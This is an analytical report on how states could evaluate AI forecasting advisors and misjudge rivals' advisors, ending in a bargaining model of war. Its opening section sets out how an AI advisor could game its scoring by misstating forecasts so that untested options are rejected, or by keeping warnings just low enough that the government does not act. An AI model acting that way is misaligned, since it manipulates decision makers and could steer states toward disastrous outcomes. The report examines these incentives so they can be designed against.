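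An advisor can even improve its score by misstating its forecast for one option, so that the state rejects that option and the forecast is never tested. Suppose the state always picks the option with the lower stated risk of war, and the advisor's own estimates are 40% if the state negotiates and 95% if it issues an ultimatum. If the advisor reports both honestly, the state negotiates and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 99% for negotiating, the state issues the ultimatum, and the advisor's expected score improves to 0.0475 because a near-certain war is easy to forecast. A developer who trains an advisor on its scored forecasts would, even without intending to, reward it for steering governments towards outcomes that are easy to predict, including disastrous ones.

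### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an advisor puts the chance of an invasion at 70%. The government sends troops, the rival calls off the attack, and the advisor gets a poor Brier score of 0.49. An advisor that had said 10% would have scored 0.01 if the government had sent the troops anyway.

The advisor could avoid this penalty by giving two conditional forecasts, such as a 70% chance of invasion if the government does nothing and 15% if it sends troops. When the government sends troops and no invasion follows, the 15% forecast scores 0.0225. But the 70% forecast goes untested, and the peace provides very little evidence about it. A sceptic who thinks the rival is bluffing might give a 5% chance of invasion with or without the troops. Without the troops, an invasion would have favoured the advisor over the sceptic by 14 to 1, and peace would have favoured the sceptic by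 about 3 to 1. With the troops in place, peace favours the sceptic by only 1.12 to 1.

If the advisor has to give a single unconditional forecast, no number may be accurate. Suppose its conditional forecasts are right and the government sends troops whenever the stated chance exceeds 60%. If the advisor says 70%, the government sends troops and the true chance falls to 15%, but if it says 15%, the government sends none and the true chance is 70%. The advisor gets its best expected Brier score, 0.22, by saying exactly 60%, the highest forecast that doesn't lead the government to send troops. Any higher forecast would score 0.33 or worse. Training on such forecasts could teach an advisor to keep its warnings just low enough that the government doesn't act.

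### Honest forecasts by lottery

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit from misleading such a market. For example, a company plans to invest in either solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the trader can expect to gain 2/9 of a point.

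Othman and Sandholm analysed the same problem for a single expert in 2010. They proved, as Chen and colleagues explain, that if the forecasts fully determine the decision maker's choice, no scoring rule can always make honest forecasting the expert's best strategy. This is because experts have no reason to be accurate about options that nobody will try.

The solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score by that chance:

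Score = ordinary score for the option taken / probability of taking it

If the state has a 5% chance of conceding, the advisor's forecast of what would follow a concession counts 20 times as much when the state does concede. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the advisor's expected score is the same as if the ministry could score the forecasts for both options every time. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones carry more weight.

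In theory, the state can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as it likes, but small chances make the scores very noisy. With a 5% chance of conceding, the ministry would need about 20 times as many decisions to compare two advisors' forecasts for that option, or roughly 35,000 instead of 1,760 to detect a difference of 0.01.

Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. This method requires no lottery. If the expert's reward rises in proportion to how much the state values the result, the expert does best by recommending the option with the highest expected value. However, the reward doesn't measure how good the recommendation was, because a bad one can earn the same reward through luck.

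An AI advisor doesn't need to be paid, but a developer could train it with either kind of reward. In simulations by Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, learning programs improved their reports using scores of the kind Chen and colleagues describe.

### What a state could leave to chance

No government will let a lottery decide whether to give up territory or go to war. In the border example, conceding raises the chance of war by 15 percentage points, so a lottery with a 5% chance of conceding would add 0.75 points to the risk of war in every such crisis. A leader who drew "concede" would probably ignore the result. Once developers expected leaders to do this, the advisor would again have no reason to forecast the unused option honestly.

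Smaller decisions are more suitable for randomisation. A ministry could randomise which fishing boats its coastguard inspects, whether it makes a routine protest publicly or privately, or which of two similar offers it sends first. If officials think two options are about equally good, they lose almost nothing by choosing between them by lottery.

They could also randomise whether to follow the advisor. Officials would follow its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of a set of similar small disputes and decide without it in the other half. The difference in average results would measure how much the advice added to the officials' own judgment. If the advisor raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the ministry would need about 390 disputes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A good result would justify using the advisor for fishing disputes, but it would be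 much weaker evidence about its advice on a blockade.

### Outcome bias

Without a comparison group, people tend to judge advice by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%.

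Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. People rated decisions that ended well 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those that ended badly. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations, so telling an inquiry to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

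Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. If an evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that there were warning signs. Outcomes can also improve the probabilities used in similar decisions later. With an AI advisor, a ministry has less need to infer from the outcome what the advisor knew, because it can save every document the advisor read and every answer it gave.

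### Grading the reasoning

A ministry can instead judge the advice by the information available at the time. Graders would ideally read the saved advice before the outcome is known and check whether the advisor considered the main options, whether its probabilities fit the evidence, and whether the recommendation follows from them. Suppose a war would cost 100 units, and the advisor forecast a 5% chance of war with reinforcement and 20% without it. Reinforcing would then prevent an average loss of 15 units, so a recommendation to reinforce at a cost of 40 units would need some other justification, such as the value of the territory.

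This kind of grading can also show where an advisor goes wrong. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) presents a backtest of 1,417 questions that records each AI system's full reasoning. All the systems search the same fixed collection of 15 million documents, so an evaluator can distinguish poor research from poor judgment.

A convincing argument can earn a good grade even if it rests on a false picture of the rival. To help catch this, the state can have the advisor predict the steps between the decision and the final result, such as whether the rival will move fuel to the border this week. Those predictions resolve quickly, at least for the option the state takes. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in a computer game, where every intermediate prediction could be checked against the game's records. Between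 4.7% and 9.5% of the models' predictions beat a simple benchmark on the final answer but not on the steps leading to it, so checking only the final answers would have given those predictions too much credit.

### Conditional forecasts are not causal forecasts

A recommendation depends on what an action would cause, but an ordinary conditional forecast estimates what is likely if the action happens, whatever the reason. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. Its explanation was that Congress would probably pass such a law only after a severe shock, so the law would be a sign of danger and not its cause. This may be a good conditional forecast, but a senator could easily read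 it as a reason to vote against the pause.

The same thing can happen in a border crisis. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival is planning an attack, and the state is more likely to reinforce the border if the rival is planning one.

| | Rival is planning an attack | Rival isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state reinforces | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of war if it reinforces | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of war if it doesn't | 70% | 2% |

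Reinforcing makes war less likely in both columns. But most of the states that reinforce are facing a planned attack, so the conditional forecasts of war are 28% if the state reinforces and 4% if it doesn't. To get the causal forecasts, the advisor has to weight the two columns 20% and 80% whether or not the state reinforces. The chance of war is then 9% with reinforcement and 16% without it.

Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company builds causal forecasts in roughly this way, by combining conditional forecasts over many background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. No studies have shown how well this works. The method would fail if the list of factors left out an important one, such as a secret promise of help from the rival's ally.

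FutureSearch uses a simpler method, telling its AI system to imagine advising the person about to decide. It says the method needs four conditions: a specific person decides, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A president deciding tonight whether to launch a strike might meet all four, but a parliament debating sanctions it can lift next year would not. FutureSearch sells the system, and its published track record covers ordinary forecasts. The only support it gives for its causal forecasts is its own claim that the reasoning looks as good as a great human forecaster's.

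Asking afterwards what would have happened is even harder, because the answer must account for what the actual events revealed. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a computer program, but got less than half of the questions right when they had to work out from one run what a different input would have produced. Those models are old and the tasks were about code, but a ministry should be wary of asking an advisor whether its advice prevented a war.

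### Replaying a game with one thing changed

An earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems weak on conditional questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight, because an evaluator can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give models a report on a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. For a question about the effect of a change, they copy the saved game, make the change and play the copy forward. They have tried two changes so far: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving a civilisation 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed games better when they knew about the change, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

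Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, received a placebo question, which had conditional wording but no real change. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 for ordinary questions, so the wording alone did not worsen its forecasts. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and the tests are too small to rank advisors.

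Li and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 475 Freeciv games and eleven models. They made eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering one civilisation's attitude to another, and compared each changed game with an unchanged copy. They scored the predicted effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities, a prediction of 25 scores −0.5. Chance events in the game limit even a forecaster with complete knowledge of its rules and current state to about 0.39.

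In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but all eleven scored below zero on size. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo changes as after real ones. An advisor that misjudges size might correctly predict that reinforcing a border lowers the risk of war but badly overestimate how much. A state might then pay for reinforcements expecting the risk to fall from 20% to 5%, when it would fall only to 18%, which may not justify the cost.

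Li and colleagues also tested advice directly. A fixed AI player made a plan, then either reviewed it alone or revised it with help from one of four advisors. The researchers played each plan forward for 20 turns, four times. The table shows how much the advice changed the player's game score compared with reviewing the plan alone. The other columns place each advisor on a scale from a minimal score (0%) to the estimated best possible score (100%).

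| Advisor | Gain from advice | Ordinary forecasts | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 34% | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 37% | 3% | 27% |

Kimi K3 made the best ordinary forecasts but gave the worst advice. If the two skills were unrelated, the best forecaster of the four advisors would also give the worst advice a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that useful advice goes with skill at inferring hidden facts and predicting effects. The table supports only the link with inferring hidden facts, because Sol gave the most useful advice but was the worst at predicting effects. The ranking on hidden traits and rules matches the ranking on advice exactly. A single ranking would match by chance once in 24 times, but this was the best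 match of three, which makes a chance match more likely.

The replays can expose a false alarm that would look like successful deterrence in real life. In one game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and this slowed the player's research. In another, Opus identified that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one, and got the player to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

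A ministry could test its own advisor in the same way, with its officials making the original plans. Lee and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real rivals, because Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules. A real rival might learn which warnings make the other side send troops, then stage false alarms to wear it down.

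## Judging a rival's advisor from outside

A state can rarely question a rival's advisor, so it has to judge the advice indirectly, from public benchmark scores, the models that the rival's companies release, estimates of computing power and staff, intelligence reports and the rival's decisions.

### Public scores

In early October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% between the two countries' best models, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model scored 28% lower than the leading American one, 47 points to 65, on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. Some of the change was real, because American companies had released stronger models in the meantime. But Artificial Analysis had also added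 benchmarks on which the Chinese models did worse, and the two articles may not have used the same measure.

Ranks are even less stable. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the same index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because other companies released newer models. A ministry that tracked only the rank might have thought Kimi K3 had got worse.

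### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office now called CAISSI. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That November, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

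In spring 2026, how DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with American models depended heavily on who chose the benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
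| SMT 2025 (maths) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and maths but was far behind on the two tests with unpublished questions. Training on the public questions, or on similar ones, could explain this. An executive at Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But DeepSeek also did badly on the cyber questions, which are public. The science and maths tests may simply have become too easy to separate good models. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

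To combine the results, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that DeepSeek V4 answers correctly half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. This treats ability as a single quantity, although the table suggests that DeepSeek V4 is relatively strong at maths and weak at cyber tasks. The formula doesn't show whether strategic advice would be one of the model's strengths or weaknesses.

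In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* tested a model from Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding (open-weight means anyone can download the parameters). But on PortBench, which Z.ai can't have trained on, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

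*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight models with closed ones the same month. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the network attack comparison less because it rests on few simulated networks.

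| Source | Chinese model | Test | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own choice of benchmarks | 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Just under 7 months |
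| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | Over 7 months |

A lag of six months means that the Chinese model matches the best American model released six months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. But it soon looked wide again on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another benchmark, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks.

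None of these evaluations tested strategic advice. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. In the US test closest to political judgment, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This may be a warning sign about their advice on Taiwan, but a model can repeat an official line in public answers and still forecast well when a general asks for a probability. The US centre's stated priorities help to explain the omission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names cyber, biological and chemical risks as the focus of its national security tests.

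Others have inferred the quality of a rival's AI advisors from indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese AI three to twelve months behind. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report, cites coding scores and then states that the leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Coding scores are weak evidence of those abilities. A ministry could get much better evidence by downloading the models and testing them on live forecasting questions and its own secret wargames. The CSIS nuclear benchmark has tested DeepSeek, GLM and ERNIE in simulated crises, but it recorded their choices without assessing whether they were good.

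### What a downloaded model leaves out

A rival has access to at least the best open-weight model, since its officials can download it too. They may also have a much better model, or may be using a worse one.

Foreign testers can easily underestimate even a model they have downloaded. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models. Developers also decide when outsiders get access. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The British and American testers of Kimi K3 could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

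A Chinese ministry has a harder task, because the best American models are closed. It can query the public versions, but those have safeguards that were off when CAISI measured American models. These safeguards can make a model refuse a task it is able to do, so a Chinese tester could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

In either case, outsiders can't see the harness, the software that runs a model's searches and combines its answers. Astral Codex Ten relays a Metaculus finding that a good forecasting harness improves results as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. By this reckoning, the best AI forecasters in July 2026 should have scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the best professionals. AI systems gain about 0.9 points a month, so the harness accounted for about eight points, and models without one would have scored about 23. An outsider who saw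 only the score of 23 would have expected AI to catch up with the professionals in about 14 months, although the best systems were about six months away. The nine-month estimate was about nine months old by July 2026, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind American models on CAISI's benchmarks. Suppose a rival's public models are also eight months behind in forecasting, though it is far from certain that a gap in maths and coding corresponds to an equal gap in forecasting. If the rival's advisor has a private harness that improves forecasting as much as nine months of model progress, it would be a month ahead of an American model without a harness, but still eight months behind an American advisor with an equally good one. The public scores would be the same in both cases.

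Harnesses affect other skills too. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding a common kind of software flaw, slightly better than two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. Semgrep designed both the test and the winning system, so the gap may overstate its system's advantage. A model can also run in a harness from another country. According to the notes for *GLM-5.3* (2026), its developer ran the model inside Claude Code for one cyber benchmark.

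Even competitors can't easily see some of what makes a harness good. Hindustan Times reports that the best forecasting systems have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. The British start-up Mantic also gives its system data from behind paywalls.

A government can supply much better private data than that. Suppose an event has a 30% chance given public information, so a perfect forecaster without secrets has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose the rival has a spy whose yes-or-no report on the event is right 90% of the time. The correct forecast becomes 79% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", and the expected score improves to 0.084. The rival's advisor could misjudge both probabilities by 30 percentage points and still score about 0.17, better than the perfect forecaster without secrets. For questions like this, the quality of the rival's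 spies matters more than the quality of its model, and no test of the model can measure how good the spies are.

### Chips, money and staff

A state can judge which models a rival's companies can train partly from estimates of their computing power. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that such limits, together with tighter protection of American models, could widen China's lag to nine months, from between three and six.

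But Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a count of the chips inside China would have understated how many they used. They may also have needed fewer chips than expected. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. If the agencies are right, some of the computing power behind the Chinese models was in American data centres.

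A rival's chips are much weaker evidence about its advisor than about the model inside it, because running an advisor takes so little computing power. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that drew on 212 sources. At that price, a ministry could buy 1,000 forecasts a day for about $2.9 million a year. The spending would not stand out in a defence budget, nor would the computing stand out in a satellite photograph of a data centre.

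Staff numbers and budgets are also poor guides to the quality of a rival's advisor. One man's cheaply built bot won the Metaculus Cup, beating well-funded start-ups. A government may have a large programme because it takes AI advice seriously, or because nothing it has tried has worked yet.

### What intelligence could add

Intelligence collection can supply information that benchmarks miss. A source inside the rival's ministry might reveal which model it uses, which databases the model can search and who reads the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese models (2026) includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and a classified annex. The report also warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is one reason to use sources as well as tests.

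The most useful evidence a state could obtain would be the rival advisor's dated forecasts, because it could score them once the questions resolved. It would need many forecasts to compare that advisor with its own. With 40 stolen forecasts and the standard deviation of 0.15 from the earlier calculation, the state would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average Brier score only if the difference was at least 0.066. The state's own advisor would also need to have answered the same questions at the time, because an advisor answering later might already have information about the outcomes.

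Stolen forecasts are unlikely to be a fair sample. Officials pass around the alarming ones and the ones that turned out to be right, so a spy is most likely to see those. A rival may also hide its best system or exaggerate a mediocre one, and either would introduce an error that all the reports share. Suppose each report about the rival's lead or lag has an independent error of about four months, plus a shared error of about six months because all the reports trace back to the same official claims. One report is then typically off by 7.2 months, and the average of five is still off by 6.3. A second kind of evidence, such as the stolen forecasts, would help more than a sixth report.

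### Three crises won out of four

The rival's decisions are the only evidence that reflects everything at once, including the harness, the secrets and the leaders' willingness to listen, which also makes them very hard to attribute to the advisor.

Suppose a rival wins three of four crises, and an intelligence chief wants to know whether the rival's advisor is good. The rival's position, meaning its forces and the skill of its leaders, may be weak or strong. Its advisor may be ordinary or good, and a good one adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning each crisis. If the crises are independent and the rival wins each with probability p, the probability of exactly three wins is 4p³(1 − p).

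| Rival's position and advisor | Chance of winning each crisis | Chance of three wins in four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, ordinary advisor | 40% | 15.4% |
| Weak, good advisor | 50% | 25.0% |
| Strong, ordinary advisor | 70% | 41.2% |
| Strong, good advisor | 80% | 41.0% |

If all four combinations were equally likely at the start, the three wins favour a good advisor by only 1.17 to 1. The chief should raise the estimate that the advisor is good from 50% to 54%, and the estimate that the rival's position is strong from 50% to 67%. If the chief already knows that the position is strong, the record provides almost no evidence about the advisor, since the last two rows are practically the same.

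The leaders may also ignore the advice. If they follow a good advisor only half the time, the advisor adds five points to their chances instead of ten, and the chief's estimate should rise only to 52%. Japan's mock cabinet of 1941 gave its government sound advice about a war with the United States, but nobody in Washington could have inferred the quality of that advice from the attack on Pearl Harbor.

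Observing more crises would help, but very slowly. Even if the chief knew that this rival would win 70% of its crises with an ordinary advisor, he or she would need to observe about 150 crises to have an 80% chance of detecting an advisor that raised the rate to 80%. The rival also chooses some of its crises. An advisor that talks its leaders out of hopeless confrontations may be excellent, but outsiders never see the crises it prevented. A rival that confronts only weak neighbours can build an impressive record without an advisor.

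The details of a crisis can reveal more than the result. If the rival moves its reserves to the right port two days before a secret landing, it probably expected the landing, but the warning could have come from a spy with a copy of the plan rather than from the AI advisor.

### Russian and Ukrainian forces in 2022

Before February 2022, the US government correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. American officials also feared that Kyiv would fall within days. Russian troops failed to take the city and had withdrawn from the area around it by early April. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

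Analysts could count Russia's tanks, aircraft and battalions, but they found it much harder to judge from outside how well its officers would coordinate an attack, whether fuel would reach the front, or how hard Ukrainians would fight. They underestimated Ukraine's defence, though six months earlier a similar difficulty had led US analysts to overestimate the Afghan army, which had more soldiers and better equipment on paper than the Taliban but collapsed sooner than they expected.

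One surprising result doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. If one analyst gave Kyiv an 80% chance of falling within days and another gave it 30%, Kyiv's survival favours the second analyst by only 3.5 to 1. But analysts could also check other failures in the invasion separately, such as stalled supply columns and Russia's failure to gain control of the air. These failures shared some causes, so they aren't fully independent evidence, but together they make bad luck a much less convincing explanation for a missed forecast.

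Chips and benchmark scores are to an AI advisor roughly what tanks and aircraft were to those armies. They matter, but analysts may give them too much weight because they can be counted. The harness and the leaders' willingness to listen are closer to logistics and morale, which are harder to count. The comparison holds only until fighting starts. The war exposed the condition of both armies within weeks to anyone with satellite images and a phone, but an advisor's part in a decision can stay secret long after the decision is public.

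## How errors in these judgments lead to miscalculation

Misjudging an advisor does harm when it changes a decision. A state that overrates its advisor may demand more than its rival will give up without a fight, while one that underrates it may ignore a sound warning. A standard model from political science gives a rough idea of how large such errors must be before they could lead to war.

### When no settlement satisfies both sides

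War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a region they could divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured against the value of the prize. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both do better by settling if A's share is between

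p − c_A and p + c_B

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with equal chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits are the bargaining range. But if each is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and b be B's estimate of its own. A will accept no less than a − c_A, and B no less than b − c_B. A settlement that both accept exists only if

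a + b ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B

Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. A peaceful split can satisfy both only if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.2. If each state overrates its chances by 0.12, the estimates add up to 1.24. Each then insists on at least 0.52 of the prize, and together they demand more than the whole.

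The next table shows how often the estimates would exceed 1.2 if each state's error varied independently. In the last column, each state also overrates itself by five points on average, as it might if it chose its advisor for scoring highest among many candidates.

| Standard deviation of each state's error | No average bias | Each overrates itself by 5 points on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.2% | 8% |
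| 10 points | 8% | 24% |
| 15 points | 17% | 32% |

These are the shares of disputes in which no settlement looks acceptable to both sides. They aren't probabilities of war, because governments may wait or learn more before they act.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits the model fairly well. According to Fearon, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%. Japan's excellent intelligence service had given it a better understanding of both armies, but Japan couldn't correct the Russians by telling them so, because they had no reason to believe it. A state with an excellent AI advisor would have the same difficulty, since a state with a poor one could make the same claim.

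### How much an advisor would have to matter

To apply the model to AI advisors, we have to assume above all that an advisor's quality affects the chance of winning. We also have to assume that the states can divide the prize, that they don't enjoy gambling, and that neither revises its estimate when it sees the other's demands.

Suppose a good advisor adds ten percentage points to a state's chance of winning a war, as it did for crises in the earlier example of the rival that won three out of four. If two equal states each believe that only they have a good advisor, each puts its chance of winning at 60%. Their estimates add up to 1.2, which is exactly the limit for a settlement at these costs, so they could still agree on an even split. If either state also overrated its army slightly, no settlement would be possible. If the war would cost each side only 0.05, the limit would be 1.1, and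 misjudging the advisors would be enough to rule out a settlement.

An advisor can also cause larger errors by supplying the estimate itself. If a general staff overrates its advisor and accepts a forecast of 65% without checking it when the true chance is 50%, the staff's error is 15 points, even if the advisor would be no help in the fighting.

Heavy losses make this kind of disagreement less dangerous. If war would inflict losses on each side equal to half the value of the prize, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning would have to add up to more than 2 for the disagreement to cause war, which is impossible. Overconfidence about victory is therefore an unlikely cause of nuclear war. The greater dangers are misjudging what a rival will fight for and fearing that it is about to strike first.

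### Would a rational state discount the rating?

A careful government would adjust a noisy estimate toward the average for similar disputes. Suppose the true chances in such disputes vary around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the state's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of ten. The state should then move only a fifth of the way from 50% to its estimate, because 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. An estimate of 62% becomes 52.4%. If both states did this, their errors would have to total 100 points instead of 20 to pass the limit, which would practically never happen.

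This works only if the states know how noisy their estimates are. If both thought the typical error was two points when it was really ten, they would treat 86% of the gap as real, and they would pass the limit in about 5% of disputes instead of 8%. A vendor's exaggerated claims about accuracy can therefore be dangerous even if its forecasts are unbiased.

Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) raises a deeper objection, that a state should also learn from its rival's willingness to fight. It illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. If both bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

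Two rational players, Alice and Bob, will never bet, however well they roll. If each bets only on a 4 or more, Bob must have at least a 4 to accept Alice's bet, so her 4 can at best tie. Bob will reason the same way, so neither should bet on a 4. If both bet only on a 5 or 6, a 5 can at best tie, so they shouldn't bet on that either. That leaves only sixes, which always tie and cost both players the fee.

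Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. If two states start with the same beliefs before receiving any secret information, and either can obtain a settlement instead of fighting, then mutual optimism can't cause a war between them. The result holds even if leaders ignore some bad news, but it can fail if the states start with different beliefs.

That exception matters for AI advisors. A state that sees its rival preparing to fight should consider that the rival's advisor may have information it lacks. But if the state thinks that advisor is poor, it will probably treat the rival's confidence as another of the advisor's mistakes. A low opinion of the rival's advisor can therefore prevent the correction that Fey and Ramsay's argument depends on.

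### A low offer to a strong rival

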